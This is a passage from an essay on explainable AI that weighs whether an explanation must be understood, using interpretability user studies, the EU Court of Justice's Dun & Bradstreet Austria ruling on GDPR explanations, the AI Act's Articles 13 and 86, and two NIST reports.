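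Experiments like these matter to Erasmus and colleagues as well as to pragmatists, though only pragmatists connect explanation with an audience. Erasmus and colleagues define an interpretation as something that makes an explanation more understandable. If LIME's output leaves people no better able to understand a text classifier, then by this definition it is not an interpretation for those people. Both sides can therefore accept the findings but would describe them differently. Wilkenfeld could say that the participants had not received an explanation that worked for them, while Erasmus and colleagues could say that the network was explainable all along but still lacked a successful interpretation.

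### Does expertise help?

The printout is presumably most likely to create understanding in people who build networks, but some evidence suggests that even they misjudge what they understand. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur, Harsha Nori and colleagues observed eleven data scientists using common interpretability tools, including one based on SHAP, and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

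*The Who in XAI* (2024), by Upol Ehsan, Samir Passi and colleagues, compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched simulated robots carry out a task and received several types of explanation, including bare numbers from the robots' calculations. Both groups trusted the numbers too much. People without an AI background tended to take them as a sign of intelligence, although they could not interpret them. People with an AI background tended to assume they could use the numbers to diagnose what a robot was doing, even when they did not know what the numbers meant.

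This study measured how people perceived the explanations, not what they understood, so it cannot show which group understood more. It does support the pragmatists' view that the same text can affect two audiences differently. It also raises a problem for a simple version of that view, which holds that we could find out whether the printout explains anything by showing it to engineers and asking them. An engineer who sees columns of weights may feel sure that he could work out why the network classed the image as dense, but only a test could show whether he can.

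## What law and technical standards require of an explanation

Some companies must by law explain automated decisions to the people affected, so judges have had to decide whether an explanation that its recipient cannot understand is enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy.

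CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had told her was a trade secret. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. In 2019 a federal court held that this information did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the company had done enough.

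CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which found signs that the company's information was false as well as lacking in detail. The score the company had sent her indicated very good credit, while the assessment the operator used implied that she could not afford €10 a month. "Equal weight" is easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe how the company had reached that assessment.

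The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. Richard de la Tour (2024), an Advocate General (independent adviser) to the Court of Justice, reports in his opinion on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the expert thought CK could not understand her profile without the formula and the rules for assigning values. To check the company's account, she would also need at least 25 comparable cases.

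### What the company had to tell her

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" requires. The Court compared the regulation's language versions and found that some emphasise how useful or relevant the information is, while others emphasise how important it is. The English and German words can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has a certain value. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another.

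It then reasoned from the purpose of the right:

1. A person subject to a fully automated decision may give her point of view and contest the decision.
2. These rights do not fully protect her if she cannot understand the reasons for the decision.
3. She therefore has a right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result.
4. The GDPR also requires companies to provide such information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form.

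The Court concluded that a company cannot meet these requirements merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The printout of the mammogram network is a detailed description of every step, so it would fail too. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that the calculation is complicated. It must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result, not only the favourable score it had sent to CK.

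The expert thought CK needed the formula to understand her profile. The Court held that the formula alone would not be enough, which doesn't rule out that she needed it. But the Court also said that the Vienna court could accept much less than the expert wanted, such as an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

Suppose a company gives each applicant 200 points, adds 10 for each year at their current address and 5 for each year of their age, and accepts anyone with at least 400. A woman of 30 whose record shows two years at her address scores 200 + 20 + 150 = 370. The company could tell her that it would have accepted her with five years at that address. She can understand this without seeing the formula, and if she has actually lived there for six years, she can contest the decision.

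However, a company with a different formula could truthfully tell her the same thing. If it started with 270 points and added 20 for each year at the address and 1 for each year of age, she would score 270 + 40 + 30 = 340, and three more years at the address would again bring her to 400. Her age counts for five times as many points under the first formula as under the second. If she suspects age discrimination, the company's answer doesn't help her. Páez made a similar complaint about methods that show people how to change an output but not why it changes.

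Richard de la Tour wanted people to receive enough information to verify that the stated method and criteria led to the result. The Court's final answer requires a true account of the procedure but does not include that test. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

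### A duty to be understood

Of the three claims about understanding, the success claim fits the ruling best. The Court held that sending a bare formula would not fulfil the company's duty. On the quality claim alone, the formula could have been a successful but poor explanation. The constitutive claim would have led to the same order, but the Court did not need to decide whether an unintelligible text can be an explanation.

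The ruling also specifies that the company must enable the person affected by the decision to understand it, so an explanation that only an engineer could understand would not be enough. Richard de la Tour says that people should not need particular technical expertise. He would let a company disclose its algorithm voluntarily if it also gave the person information that made the process understandable.

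A legal duty to make an explanation understandable does not settle what counts as an explanation. A law could require landlords to provide leases in a language their tenants can read, but a lease in another language would still be a lease. Erasmus and colleagues can say that Dun & Bradstreet already had an explanation and owed CK an interpretation of it, while Potochnik can say that the company owed her an explanation. The same letter could satisfy both accounts. But a company could not defend itself by pointing out that its system was explainable in Erasmus and colleagues' sense.

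The Court decided what information CK needed based on what she needed it for, much as Nyrup and Robinson do for medical programs. A different purpose may require different information. For example, an official checking the company's system for discrimination might need the formula that the Court considered insufficient for CK.

### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has separate provisions for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and for people affected by deployers' decisions. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must be correct, complete and comprehensible to deployers. They must also describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

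Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from deployers. It applies to decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, have legal or similarly significant effects, and that people believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right also covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

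Both articles fit the success claim, because information that its audience can't understand does not fulfil the duty. But Article 86 may require less information about the system itself than the Court required in CK's case. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a clerk refused her loan mainly because the system gave her a low score. She would understand the system's role in the decision without learning why her score was low. Courts may decide that a meaningful explanation must include the reasons for the score, but the article's wording does not clearly require them.

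Article 13 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, the requirements for high-risk systems will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. As a medical device, the mammogram network would probably fall under the later date. Its patients probably could not use Article 86, which covers a list of stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and recruitment.

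The date for Article 86 is less certain. Under the original Act it was also 2 August 2026, but the article is in a section on remedies, not among the requirements for high-risk systems. If the postponement covers only those requirements, the right to an explanation already applies. A bank could then owe an applicant an explanation more than a year before the maker of its system had to give the bank the information needed to provide it.

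### Two reports from one agency

In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency for measurement and standards, published two reports that separate explanation from understanding in different ways. Neither is legally binding. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose four principles for systems that people intend or require to be explainable:

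- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand its explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanations correctly reflect the reasons for the output or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

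The first principle, they write, is "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". The printout therefore satisfies the first and third principles, but if the doctor is the intended recipient, it does not satisfy the second. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weight satisfies the first and perhaps the second, but apparently not the third.

This notion of explanation is looser than Hempel's or even Achinstein's, since it requires neither truth nor an explainer who believes what she says. Phillips and colleagues count the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" as a simple explanation of why people should act, although it doesn't tell them why forecasters issued the warning.

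Phillips and colleagues reject the constitutive claim, since they count an unintelligible explanation as an explanation. They say that explainable systems should meet all four principles, which fits the success claim better than the quality claim. They warn that people may not recognise an explanation as one if it is not meaningful to them. Many participants in the experiments by Braverman and colleagues responded to incomprehensible work in this way.

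Separating the principles helps an agency measure explanations, because researchers can test whether patients understand a text and, separately, whether it accurately describes the system.

Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the two properties in his title are distinct requirements. He defines explanation as an accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output, often with the aim of improving the system. Interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values, so that she can make a decision. He illustrates the difference with these examples:

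| Output | Explanation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A car's "check engine" light comes on | The car's computer detected irregular fuel flow | The driver should take the car to a mechanic |
| A program advises against antibiotics | The patient's symptoms, multiplied by the model's coefficients and added up, give a 5 to 10 percent probability of bacterial illness | Antibiotics are very unlikely to help, may have side effects, and may harm others by promoting resistance |
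| A program recommends rejecting a prospective tenant | The applicant's data, entered into the model's equation, give a probability of success below the threshold | The applicant has no rental history and needs to establish one |

His psychological grounds come mainly from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people form several mental representations of the same information at once, including a detailed "verbatim" one and a simple "gist" that captures what it means to them. They do not derive the gist from the verbatim version. When they make a decision, they prefer the least precise representation that still lets them make the distinction they need.

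If one program sorts online accounts into malicious and harmless ones with 52.4 percent accuracy and another does so with 26.7 percent, a novice who just compares the numbers would choose the first. An expert would see that the first program is barely better than a coin toss if the two classes are equally common. She would also see that swapping the second program's labels would make it right 73.3 percent of the time. Broniatowski cites evidence that experts rely on gist more than novices do, and that people who are better at math or enjoy mental effort make more use of detail.

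He concludes that explanations are mainly useful to developers, while regulators, policymakers and general users need interpretations. More detail can make matters worse. In one experiment he cites, showing people a model with only a few features did not improve their predictions. It may have overloaded them with information and made them less able to correct the model's mistakes.

This research supports designing different outputs for different people, but it does not show that only the detailed kind is an explanation. "You have no rental history" answers why the program rejected the applicant, and Broniatowski himself calls a similar answer a causal explanation when a human gives it. "Take the car to a mechanic" is advice that does not answer why the light came on, so his examples of interpretation include both short explanations and advice.

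Broniatowski also co-wrote the report on the four principles, so AI researchers' conflict over definitions extends to two reports that share an author. His own report requires an explanation to be accurate, whereas the four principles treat accuracy as a separate property. He also differs from Erasmus and colleagues, for whom an interpretation always starts from an explanation. On his account, a driver can know that the light means a trip to the mechanic without having an explanation of it.

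None of the three claims clearly fits his position. He says an explanation describes the mechanism regardless of what the output means to the decision-maker, which suggests that her understanding is irrelevant. But he also defines explanations as mental representations, which must exist in someone's mind. Taken literally, this would mean that an unread printout is not an explanation. Yet elsewhere he describes a system as explaining its output by listing coefficients.

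The Court of Justice required an explanation for CK that falls between Broniatowski's two categories. The equation would be too hard for her to follow, and advice on improving her credit would not tell her what the company had done with her data. American credit rules that he quotes also require something in between. A lender that refuses credit must disclose the "principal reasons" and accurately describe the factors it actually considered. A complete list of coefficients would be accurate but would not identify the principal reasons, while advice to build a credit history might not reveal which factors the lender had used.
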